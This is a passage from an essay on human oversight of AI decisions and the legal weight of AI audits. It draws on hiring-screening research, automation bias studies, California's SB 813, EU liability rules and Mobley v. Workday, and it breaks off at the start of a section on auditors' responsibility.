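| Approver (the director) | The audit report, its limits and the alternatives to the tool | Enough understanding to question the developer and the auditors | Time to get answers before signing | Power to refuse the tool or restrict its use |
| Reviewer (the recruiter) | The application, the transcript and the tool's known weaknesses | Ability to judge an applicant without the score | Enough minutes to read each application | Power to change the result |
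| Person who can stop the tool (the operations manager) | Selection rates by job and group, complaints and notice of updates | Ability to tell a fault from ordinary variation | Regular hours for monitoring | Power to suspend the tool at once |

Each person overseeing an AI decision needs to be able to spot errors and change the result. A recruiter who spots a false transcript but can't change the result has no useful control over it. Sterz and colleagues, quoted in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), also require "self-control" and "fitting intentions", so a reviewer who is exhausted, or who only wants to clear the queue, does not provide effective oversight.

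Stopping the tool can be especially hard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists willingness among the things an overseer needs, and the economic and reputational harm from stepping in among the things that make it less feasible. An operations manager whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly may never suspend the tool, despite having the authority to do so. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI in software development, recommends practising a shutdown and recording how long it takes. The employer could do the same on a quiet day, and would find out whether recruiters still know how to select people without the tool.

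### When blame lands on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

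Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, facing many alarms at once, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they made wrong decisions because they had wrong information, and managers had ignored a filter problem that had persisted for weeks.

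The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island wrote that the equipment was "sufficiently good that, except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. An employer could reason the same way that if an audited tool passed and an applicant was still wronged, the recruiter must have been careless. In the screening case this would be unfair, because the recruiter sees only the middle group and never received the rejected applicant's file. The director, who approved the rule that sent the lowest group straight to rejection, is the better person to ask about the applicant's rejection.

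Some people directly involved in a failure do deserve blame. If the recruiter had the transcript, enough time and the power to correct the score, but approved it without checking the transcript, the employer's bad procedures would be a poor excuse.

### Rules that require human oversight

Legislators often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get around this by having an official approve each result with a click. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it.

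Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three. American judges, for example, have often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how a system reached its result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

Green also argues that rules requiring human oversight make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It still allowed courts to use the tool in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that if a tool may inform only decisions that judges would have reached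 anyway, there is no reason to use it. The oversight requirement also moves the blame for mistakes from the leaders who adopted the system to the staff who work with it.

Green's evidence shows that legislators shouldn't assume oversight works, not that it never does. He cites a study of a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A warning may not be enough, though, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

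### Whether reviewers correct a biased tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified: two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and showed who wasn't paying attention. Participants did the first round without help, then three more with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers based its moderate level of bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés.

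Since participants picked three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group. For the better-paid jobs, the results were:

| The AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
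| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and softened severe bias only slightly. They resisted severe bias a little more in the low-paid jobs. Hiring experience made no clear difference, and even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them.

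University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants began with a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. None of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants.

The experiment also shows why reviewing single decisions is a poor way to find bias. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so no participant who followed the AI chose a worse person. The unfairness appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices. Even a conscientious recruiter who reviews applications one at a time may be unable to see it, while an operations manager with the monthly figures might notice it.

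Reviewers do better in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. However, the cadets' training and experience did not seem to make them any readier to accept correct advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, as did those who viewed AI more favourably. If the recruiter can accept a score with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it, the employer has made the tool's mistakes harder to correct.

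The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search for suitable candidates and contact them about vacancies. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches and measured the ratio of women's chance of selection to men's. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the recommendations reached 0.81, and those who looked at them before doing their own search reached 0.85. Women's share also rose as recruiters narrowed the candidates from those they saw in a list to those they contacted.

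Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, partly according to how difficult the job seemed, so this was not a randomised experiment. Kaya also works for Jobindex. But unlike the Washington participants, the recruiters could search more than 180,000 CVs for people the AI had missed, and the candidates they found this way were the most balanced group of all, at 0.88. An employer could similarly let its recruiter look through the rejected applications, instead of only approving or refusing the ones the tool puts forward.

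### Whether an audit changes how carefully people review

Very little research directly tests Morley and colleagues' warning that outside audits could make staff feel less responsible. Most related experiments instead test whether a certificate makes people trust a system.

One of them, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000. Some could use an AI adviser with no quality assurance, some an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German testing organisation, and some an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it would follow their preferences. A fourth group had a human adviser. Certification and proof made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI or how much money they gave it. People who were told about the proof reported understanding the adviser better than those told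 nothing, although they had learned little about how it chose investments. Reviewers who think they understand a tool may stop asking questions about it.

A certificate's effect on trust may depend on who issued it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

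An experiment by the European Commission's research centre came closer to a recruiter's situation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs applying for a job or loan. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had an AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

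The warning made no difference to how closely people followed the advice. Participants working alone slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. But even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. They overruled both systems partly to suit their own preferences, and in later interviews they asked for better guidance on when to override. If professionals ignore an explicit warning about discrimination, an employer can't expect much from forwarding an audit report to its recruiters. It would do better to turn each finding into an instruction, such as "play the recording whenever the transcript stops making sense".

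Good tools may also make recruiters less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, apparently because they put in less effort. A favourable audit might also lead recruiters to put in less effort, but nobody has shown that it does. An employer with enough recruiters could test this by planting known errors in practice applications, telling only half the recruiters about the audit, and comparing how many errors each half catches.

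### Two minutes or ten seconds

Suppose 2,400 people apply for one graduate post and the employer promises that a recruiter will review every application. At two minutes each, the review takes 80 hours, or two working weeks. At ten seconds each, it takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which fits in one working day.

At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the recruiter can read 40 words in ten seconds. That is enough for the score, the applicant's current job and perhaps a sentence of the transcript. They might notice an empty file, but they can't form their own view of the applicant, so they can only base their decision on the score they are supposed to be checking.

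The recruiter can read 480 words, about a page, in two minutes. They can see whether an answer makes sense and whether the score seems to fit it. They don't have time to watch the video as well, so they wouldn't notice if the transcript read well but reversed what the applicant said. Two minutes also doesn't guarantee independent judgement, since the Washington participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate and still copied the AI. More time may not always help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous and suggests the effect depends on the task.

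At either speed, the recruiter would struggle to notice a pattern. If 2% of applicants have the regional accent that the tool mistranscribes, that is 48 people, and a recruiter spending two minutes on each application would see one of them about every 100 minutes.

The employer can check afterwards whether a recruiter really reviewed the scores. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with its measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrules an imperfect machine is not reviewing it. If the audit found that 6% of scores are wrong, about 144 of the 2,400 should need correcting, so a recruiter who changed only three probably wasn't reviewing them.

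If the employer can spare only one recruiter for a 40-hour week, the recruiter has one minute for each of the 2,400 applications. The recruiter could instead spend ten minutes on each of 240 applications, including those with disputed scores, those with scores near the cut-off and a random sample of clear rejections. If the sample contains 120 rejections and the recruiter finds no serious mistakes, the rate of serious mistakes among clear rejections is probably below about 2.5%. Nobody would read the other 2,160 applications, and the employer would have to disclose this and offer a proper review to anyone who asks. In Europe, the rules on automated decisions may also apply.

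### The case against reviewing every decision

Some researchers would go further and say that human review makes decisions worse for certain tasks. Suppose a tool gives the right result for 940 of 1,000 applicants. A reviewer changes 100 results, correcting 30 mistakes and introducing 70 new ones. The reviewer has caught half of the tool's 60 mistakes, but accuracy has fallen from 94% to 90%. When there are only two possible results, overruling the tool improves accuracy only if more than half of the changes are right.

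Real reviewers can fail this test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports an experiment in which people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. One view is that the employer should therefore let a good tool decide and hold the director and the operations manager responsible for the results. These two can compare tools, see patterns and change the cut-off, and they have more power than a recruiter working through a queue, so blaming them is less likely to create a moral crumple zone.

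This is a good argument for routine decisions with a clear measure of success. It is weaker where the employer has no such measure, and many employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Some people also make better decisions than an algorithm recommends. *Man and machine* cites research in which a subset of judges did, so an employer could identify its best reviewers and give them the hardest cases. An applicant with a false transcript also still needs a person to look at it.

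Job applicants care about having a person involved. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants chose between hypothetical hiring processes. Adding a human decision-maker made them about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a process, a larger effect than adding a right of appeal, a chance to opt out or a bias audit. The study measured what applicants prefer, not whether it protects them, and an employer that added a ten-second human review just to satisfy them would be misleading them.

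The employer should therefore put most of the responsibility on the people who choose and monitor the tool, and use reviewers where they can help. A recruiter can allow for a faulty microphone, compare a disputed transcript with the recording, or look for good candidates the tool has missed. Recruiters won't have time for this if they routinely have to approve thousands of scores.

### What the decision to buy or release should record

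Green proposes that a government agency should justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The agency would have to publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. A private employer has no similar public to ask, but the director can still write a few pages before signing the contract. A developer can keep much the same record when it releases a product. It should state:

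- **Who decided, and what they decided.** This means a named person, the version of the tool, the jobs it will screen and the cut-off, along with any uses the director has ruled out.
- **Why the employer needs the tool.** The director should compare it with the realistic alternatives, including a simpler test or more recruiters, and say who loses if the tool is wrong.
- **What the director relied on.** The record should list the audits and tests, the important questions they left open, and any advice against the purchase.
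- **What reviewers will do.** It should give the number of applications, the minutes available for each and what reviewers can see and change. It should also include evidence that their review improves the results, or admit that there is none yet.
- **Who can stop the tool.** It should name that person and a deputy, the results that would lead them to act, how long a practice shutdown took, and how the employer will select people in the meantime.
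- **When the approval expires.** A fixed date, or a major update if that comes sooner, forces someone to make the decision again.

If the tool later harms someone, this record lets the employer ask the right person why it happened. It also protects the recruiter, who can show that the director allowed ten seconds for each application. The director may be reluctant to sign a record of that limit, and might instead hire another recruiter or buy a different tool.

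## What an audit proves in court after harm

When someone sues over a harm that an AI system helped cause, the defendant will probably produce its audit report. Suppose an outside body has certified an AI system that alerts nurses when a patient's condition worsens. One night the system raises no alarm, a patient suffers brain damage, and the family sues the developer. The law could treat the certificate in four ways, which differ in how much they help the developer.

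| Weight of the certificate | What it means for the family | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | They lose, even if the developer was careless | California's SB 813 in March 2025 |
| Presumption of care | The court assumes that the developer was careful unless they produce evidence against it | SB 813 in May 2025 |
| Evidence only | They must prove carelessness, and the court considers the certificate along with everything else | SB 813 as signed in September 2026 |
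| None | They must prove that a defect caused the injury, but the developer's care is no defence | The EU's new product liability rules |

California legislators moved through the first three while working on a single bill.

### Certification as a complete defence

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a defendant sued over personal injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by showing that the AI was certified at the time. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The analysis interprets the defence as protecting everyone involved, so the hospital would have escaped liability along with the developer. The defence would not have helped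 the employer in the screening case, because a rejected applicant has suffered neither personal injury nor property damage.

Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill. It argued that expert bodies, unlike fixed regulations, could adjust their standards as the technology changed. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Fathom compared these bodies to the organisations that set standards for financial reporting and green buildings. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported the bill, partly because they thought it would give AI companies a reason to find and reduce foreseeable risks.

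Certification would have been voluntary, so the bill offered developers legal protection in return for letting outsiders inspect their products and telling them about accidents. A developer that accepted might well build safer systems than one that refused all inspection and faced lawsuits without the protection.

The defence can also seem fair. A developer might run every test experts ask for and still lose in court, because after an accident it is easy to think of one more test that would have prevented it. If the state wants developers to follow a standard, it seems reasonable to tell them in advance that following it will be enough.

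The Judiciary Committee's analysis argued that the defence would make people less safe. Its example was a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, since problems it didn't know about could not make its conduct intentional. The analysis also predicted that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had reason to please the plants that paid them. The harshest penalty a bad certifier faced was losing its designation.

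Business groups opposed the bill too, although it offered their members protection from lawsuits. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no clear meaning, and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both worried that the certifiers would exclude people who work in the industry.

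The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts already consider whether a company followed good safety practices. A company that meets a demanding standard can therefore use its compliance to argue that it was careful, and injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier set a weak one. On this view, the bill's defence would mainly help developers held to weak standards. This is the best argument against the bill, though it leaves out the developer that meets a demanding standard and then loses because a jury misunderstands the evidence.

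### Why some medical products had a shield

American law already gives some manufacturers this kind of protection. In 1996 a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery when a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst inside it, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law, claiming among other things that Medtronic had designed the catheter badly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before Medtronic sold it, and federal law prevents states from adding safety requirements for approved devices. The court treated a verdict against the design as such a requirement.

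Justice Scalia's opinion explains why approval deserved so much weight. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weighed a device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the manufacturer needed permission for changes that affected safety and had to report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA could also withdraw its approval. A jury sees the patient the device injured but not the patients it helped. The point about juries also holds for AI, because a diagnostic system that saves hundreds of lives may still cause some deaths.

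The Supreme Court had refused the same protection to a manufacturer whose device went through a less thorough review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it let a patient sue over a failed pacemaker that the FDA had cleared for sale because it was similar to products already on the market. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours. Even full approval doesn't protect a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's requirements, since *Riegel* leaves states free to provide damages for that.

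Michigan went further for medicines in 1995, when it passed a law protecting a drug company from liability for an injury if the FDA had approved the drug and the company had complied with the approval. The law made exceptions, for instance for a company that had deceived or bribed the FDA. Patients elsewhere could sue over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but the law prevented Michigan patients from doing so. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023.

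The Vioxx case shows a weakness of any legal protection that depends on approval before sale. Some harms become clear only after many people have used a product. Even if none of the 3,000 people in a drug's trials suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in a thousand. The FDA's requirements were the same in every state, so the repeal doesn't prove that the immunity made drugs more dangerous. But the immunity left patients in Michigan to pay for injuries from a risk that the FDA had underestimated.

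### Whether AI certification deserves the same shield

The certification in the March 2025 bill had little in common with the FDA's full review. The FDA is a public body that can keep a device off the market, and a manufacturer can't turn to a more lenient one. Under the bill, a developer could choose among private certifiers or go uncertified. The attorney general had to judge each certifier's plan but could not change it. The FDA also has decades of experience with clinical trials, while researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the most serious risks from AI.

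Another difference is that Medtronic had to sell the catheter the FDA had approved, while a developer may change an AI system every month. The bill required certifiers to specify which updates would need a new certificate. If a certifier had exempted major updates, a developer could have used the certificate for a system that had changed considerably since the tests.

Protection from liability would be easier to justify for a narrow product that a public body has tested thoroughly and that the developer can't change without permission. Some AI systems may already qualify, because the FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device and *Riegel* applies to any device with full approval. But most AI devices have reached the market by the shorter review routes, so the hospital alarm's developer would probably have to defend itself in court, like the pacemaker's manufacturer.

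### A presumption of care

By the time of the April hearing, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of 1 May 2025. If a certified system injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The injured person could rebut that presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Deployers lost their protection, so the family could have sued the hospital as before.

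It is hard to say how much this would have helped developers. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless. If the family found an engineer's email warning that the alarm missed some patients, they could use it both to prove negligence and to overcome the presumption. A family with no such evidence would probably have lost even without the presumption.

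The presumption could still have mattered in cases between these extremes. The developer holds most of the evidence about an AI system, and a court might have dismissed a claim before the family had seen any of it. A presumption is much fairer if the injured person can first obtain the test results, the complaints from other customers and the full audit report. With that access, it would be a reasonable compromise, because a careful developer would get some benefit from certification and a careless one could still lose.

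The compromise did not save the bill that year. The appropriations committee held it back on 23 May 2025, according to LegiScan's record of the bill's progress, *CA SB813*.

### An audit as evidence

The bill McNerney revived in January 2026 would have created a state commission to study AI standards and designate certifiers. The Senate's summary of that version doesn't mention a presumption of care. By June, the bill also required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and a more demanding one for safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every field that uses AI, from healthcare to transport. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records an amendment, agreed for a hearing on 1 July, that settled how much an audit would count in court. Legislators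 dropped the commission in August but kept the amendment, and the final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", but developers and deployers don't have to hire one. Section 8898.4(b) of the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, covers lawsuits over harm from an AI system. It says the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified through the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

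This wording can help either side because it covers any audit that was performed, whether or not the system passed. The hospital patient's family could use an audit as evidence if the auditor had warned about missed alarms and the developer had done nothing. But under the Act, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable.

An audit under the Act may also reveal little about the product, because the Act defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A good report might show that the developer had a sensible procedure for testing alarms, but the family's lawyer could still show that this alarm failed. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for auditors, so courts may not have to apply the section for some time.

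Courts have long treated common safety practices much the same way. In March 1928, two tugs, one the T.J. Hooper, were towing barges of coal up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed weather reports that would have persuaded them to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of the tugs liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

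So a developer could still lose after showing that it ran the same tests as its competitors. Suppose every company that sells screening tools tests them for differences by sex and race but not by regional accent. A court that took Hand's approach could find them all careless, especially if testing accents would cost little, as the tugs' radios would have. Hand was judging an informal custom, and a court might give more weight to a standard written by independent experts. But American courts generally treat even compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, not proof, unless a legislature has decided otherwise.

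Connecticut has reached a similar position. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that the state's Senate removed a "safe harbor program" from its AI bill and added a pilot scheme for independent verification. King and Ray (2026), in *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*, explain that up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems from July 2027. Their assessments can serve as evidence in certain private lawsuits, but they create no safe harbour or presumption and are not a defence when the state enforces the law.

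The Connecticut law also shows employers what makes an audit persuasive. Since 1 October 2026, using an automated system has not been a defence to a discrimination claim there. However, a court or the state's human rights commission may consider the employer's efforts to prevent bias, including the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of its tests, as quoted in Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. King and Ray add that the court or commission can consider the test results and how the employer responded to them. In the screening case, a two-year-old report that pools many employers' data would be weak on recency and scope. Last month's figures for the employer's own graduate jobs, with a record of what it changed because of them, would be much stronger evidence.

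### European rules that leave responsibility in place

European legislators have given certificates some uses but have not let them end anyone's responsibility. Under Article 42(4) of the GDPR, a certified organisation stays responsible for complying, and data protection authorities keep their powers. The organisation can use the certificate as part of its evidence of compliance, and an authority has to take it into account when setting a fine. So if the employer's handling of applicants' recordings was certified but unlawful, the employer might pay a smaller fine, but the applicants could still claim compensation.

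Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, then sign a declaration that it does. Under Article 47(4), the developer assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up this declaration. Developers of hiring tools will generally do the assessment without an outside body. If they follow European standards officially recognised for this purpose, authorities will presume that they meet the requirements those standards cover. That presumption is about compliance with the Act, so an injured person could still argue that the developer was careless.

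These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If the hospital alarm was defective, the developer can't avoid paying by showing that it hired excellent auditors.

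Complying with safety rules also helps a manufacturer in court less than breaking them hurts it. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume it was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The directive contains no presumption that a compliant product is safe. Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to produce evidence it was ordered to disclose. A developer that wants to rely on a favourable audit may therefore have to produce unfavourable ones too.

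An audit could still support one defence. In most cases a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A clean audit is only weak evidence that discovery was impossible, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what these auditors found. The defence fails if, for example, a university team could have exposed the fault with a known method.

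The directive would not help the rejected applicant, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, where the employer's conduct matters more.

### Mobley v. Workday

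The most important American lawsuit about hiring tools is against a developer, Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and got none. He sued Workday in 2023 but none of the employers. Proskauer's *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts that Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency" under federal law. He tried again, arguing among other things that Workday was the employers' agent.

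Lin accepted that argument in July 2024. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) summarises her reasoning that a company can be liable in its own right if an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. Workday would probably not have counted as an agent if its software had only applied each employer's rules mechanically. But according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, Lin noted Mobley's claim that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but let the claim that its tools put certain groups at a disadvantage proceed.

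Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin, in her latest substantive ruling on 22 June 2026, mostly refused to dismiss recent additions to the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. Lin disagreed because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software penalised signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

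Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools make no hiring decisions, look only at qualifications and go through rigorous testing. No court has yet weighed that testing, because the rulings so far have addressed whether the claims can go ahead, not whether they are true.

The court will next decide whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two motions Workday filed on 10 November 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim since Lin preliminarily allowed a group action in May 2025, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each employer chooses which features to switch on. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers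 that had used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday's point about settings is reasonable, since a feature that an employer never switched on can't have rejected anyone. But an employer that did use the feature might reply that it trusted the developer's ranking, and if courts accepted both excuses, a rejected applicant would have nobody to sue. Lin's agency reasoning prevents that by making the developer a possible defendant without removing the employer, which is generally responsible for what its agent does on its behalf. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* explains that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the same theory, arguing that a vendor can act as an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure that the vendor runs.

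An audit might help Workday or an employer show that a tool did not disadvantage a group, but only if it covers that group and the stage of hiring in dispute. Audits under New York City's law compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would not help against a claim of age discrimination. A good overall result may not be enough either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency had used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted nearly 23% of the Black candidates and under 14% of the white ones, and argued that these figures showed it had not discriminated. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the final figures were no defence, because the law protects each individual whom the test had unfairly excluded. A developer could face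 the same problem if its tool passes an audit only when auditors combine the results for all the jobs it is used for.

### When a defendant blames the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has also barred anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the hospital alarm had learned from its patients and changed its own threshold, neither the developer nor the hospital could escape liability just by pointing that out.

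The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so a defendant can dispute that the AI caused the injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was more at fault. An audit is useful for all three defenses. The developer might use a clean report to argue that the failure was unforeseeable, or logs from the audit to show that the alarm had sounded and a nurse had muted it. The hospital might use the same report to show that the developer had concealed a known weakness.

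AB 316 therefore rules out the simplest version of the responsibility gap, in which a company argues that no person is to blame because the machine acted independently. It does not resolve the harder version, in which everyone took reasonable care and still could not have predicted the harm. A negligence claim then fails in California, but in the European Union the developer may have to pay under the new directive.

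### Protection from lawsuits and freedom from blame

A legislature can have good reasons to protect a developer from lawsuits, whether or not the developer treated a particular patient well. Suppose a certified diagnostic system halves the number of cancers that doctors miss, and its developer would stop selling it without that protection. Protecting the developer would then save lives. Basing the protection on certification may be right even though it will occasionally benefit a company that behaved badly, because a certificate is much easier to check than what the company's managers knew.

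A safe harbour doesn't have to leave injured people to bear the cost. In 1986, Congress gave vaccine manufacturers broad protection from lawsuits and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A safe harbour for AI would be much easier to defend if developers paid into a similar fund. The March 2025 version of SB 813 included no such fund, so a patient injured by a certified system would usually have received nothing.

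Someone might object that a legal standard can also settle the moral question. If an elected legislature has asked experts to decide how much testing is enough, a developer that honestly does that much may have done all that anyone could fairly expect. This seems right when the developer knows nothing that the experts didn't. Most people judge a builder the same way when a house built to code collapses in an earthquake that nobody had thought possible.

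If the developer's managers kept selling the alarm after engineers had found that it missed some patients, and the certifier didn't know this, a valid certificate might end the lawsuit but would not clear the developer of blame. The managers should still tell the family what they knew and warn every other hospital that uses the system.

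## What the auditor answers for

Suppose the hospital alarm's developer hid nothing, but the certifier missed a fault that a careful tester would have found. The patient's family may have a complaint against the certifier as well. The developer might hope that it no longer has to answer for whatever the certifier answers for.

### Divided and additive responsibility

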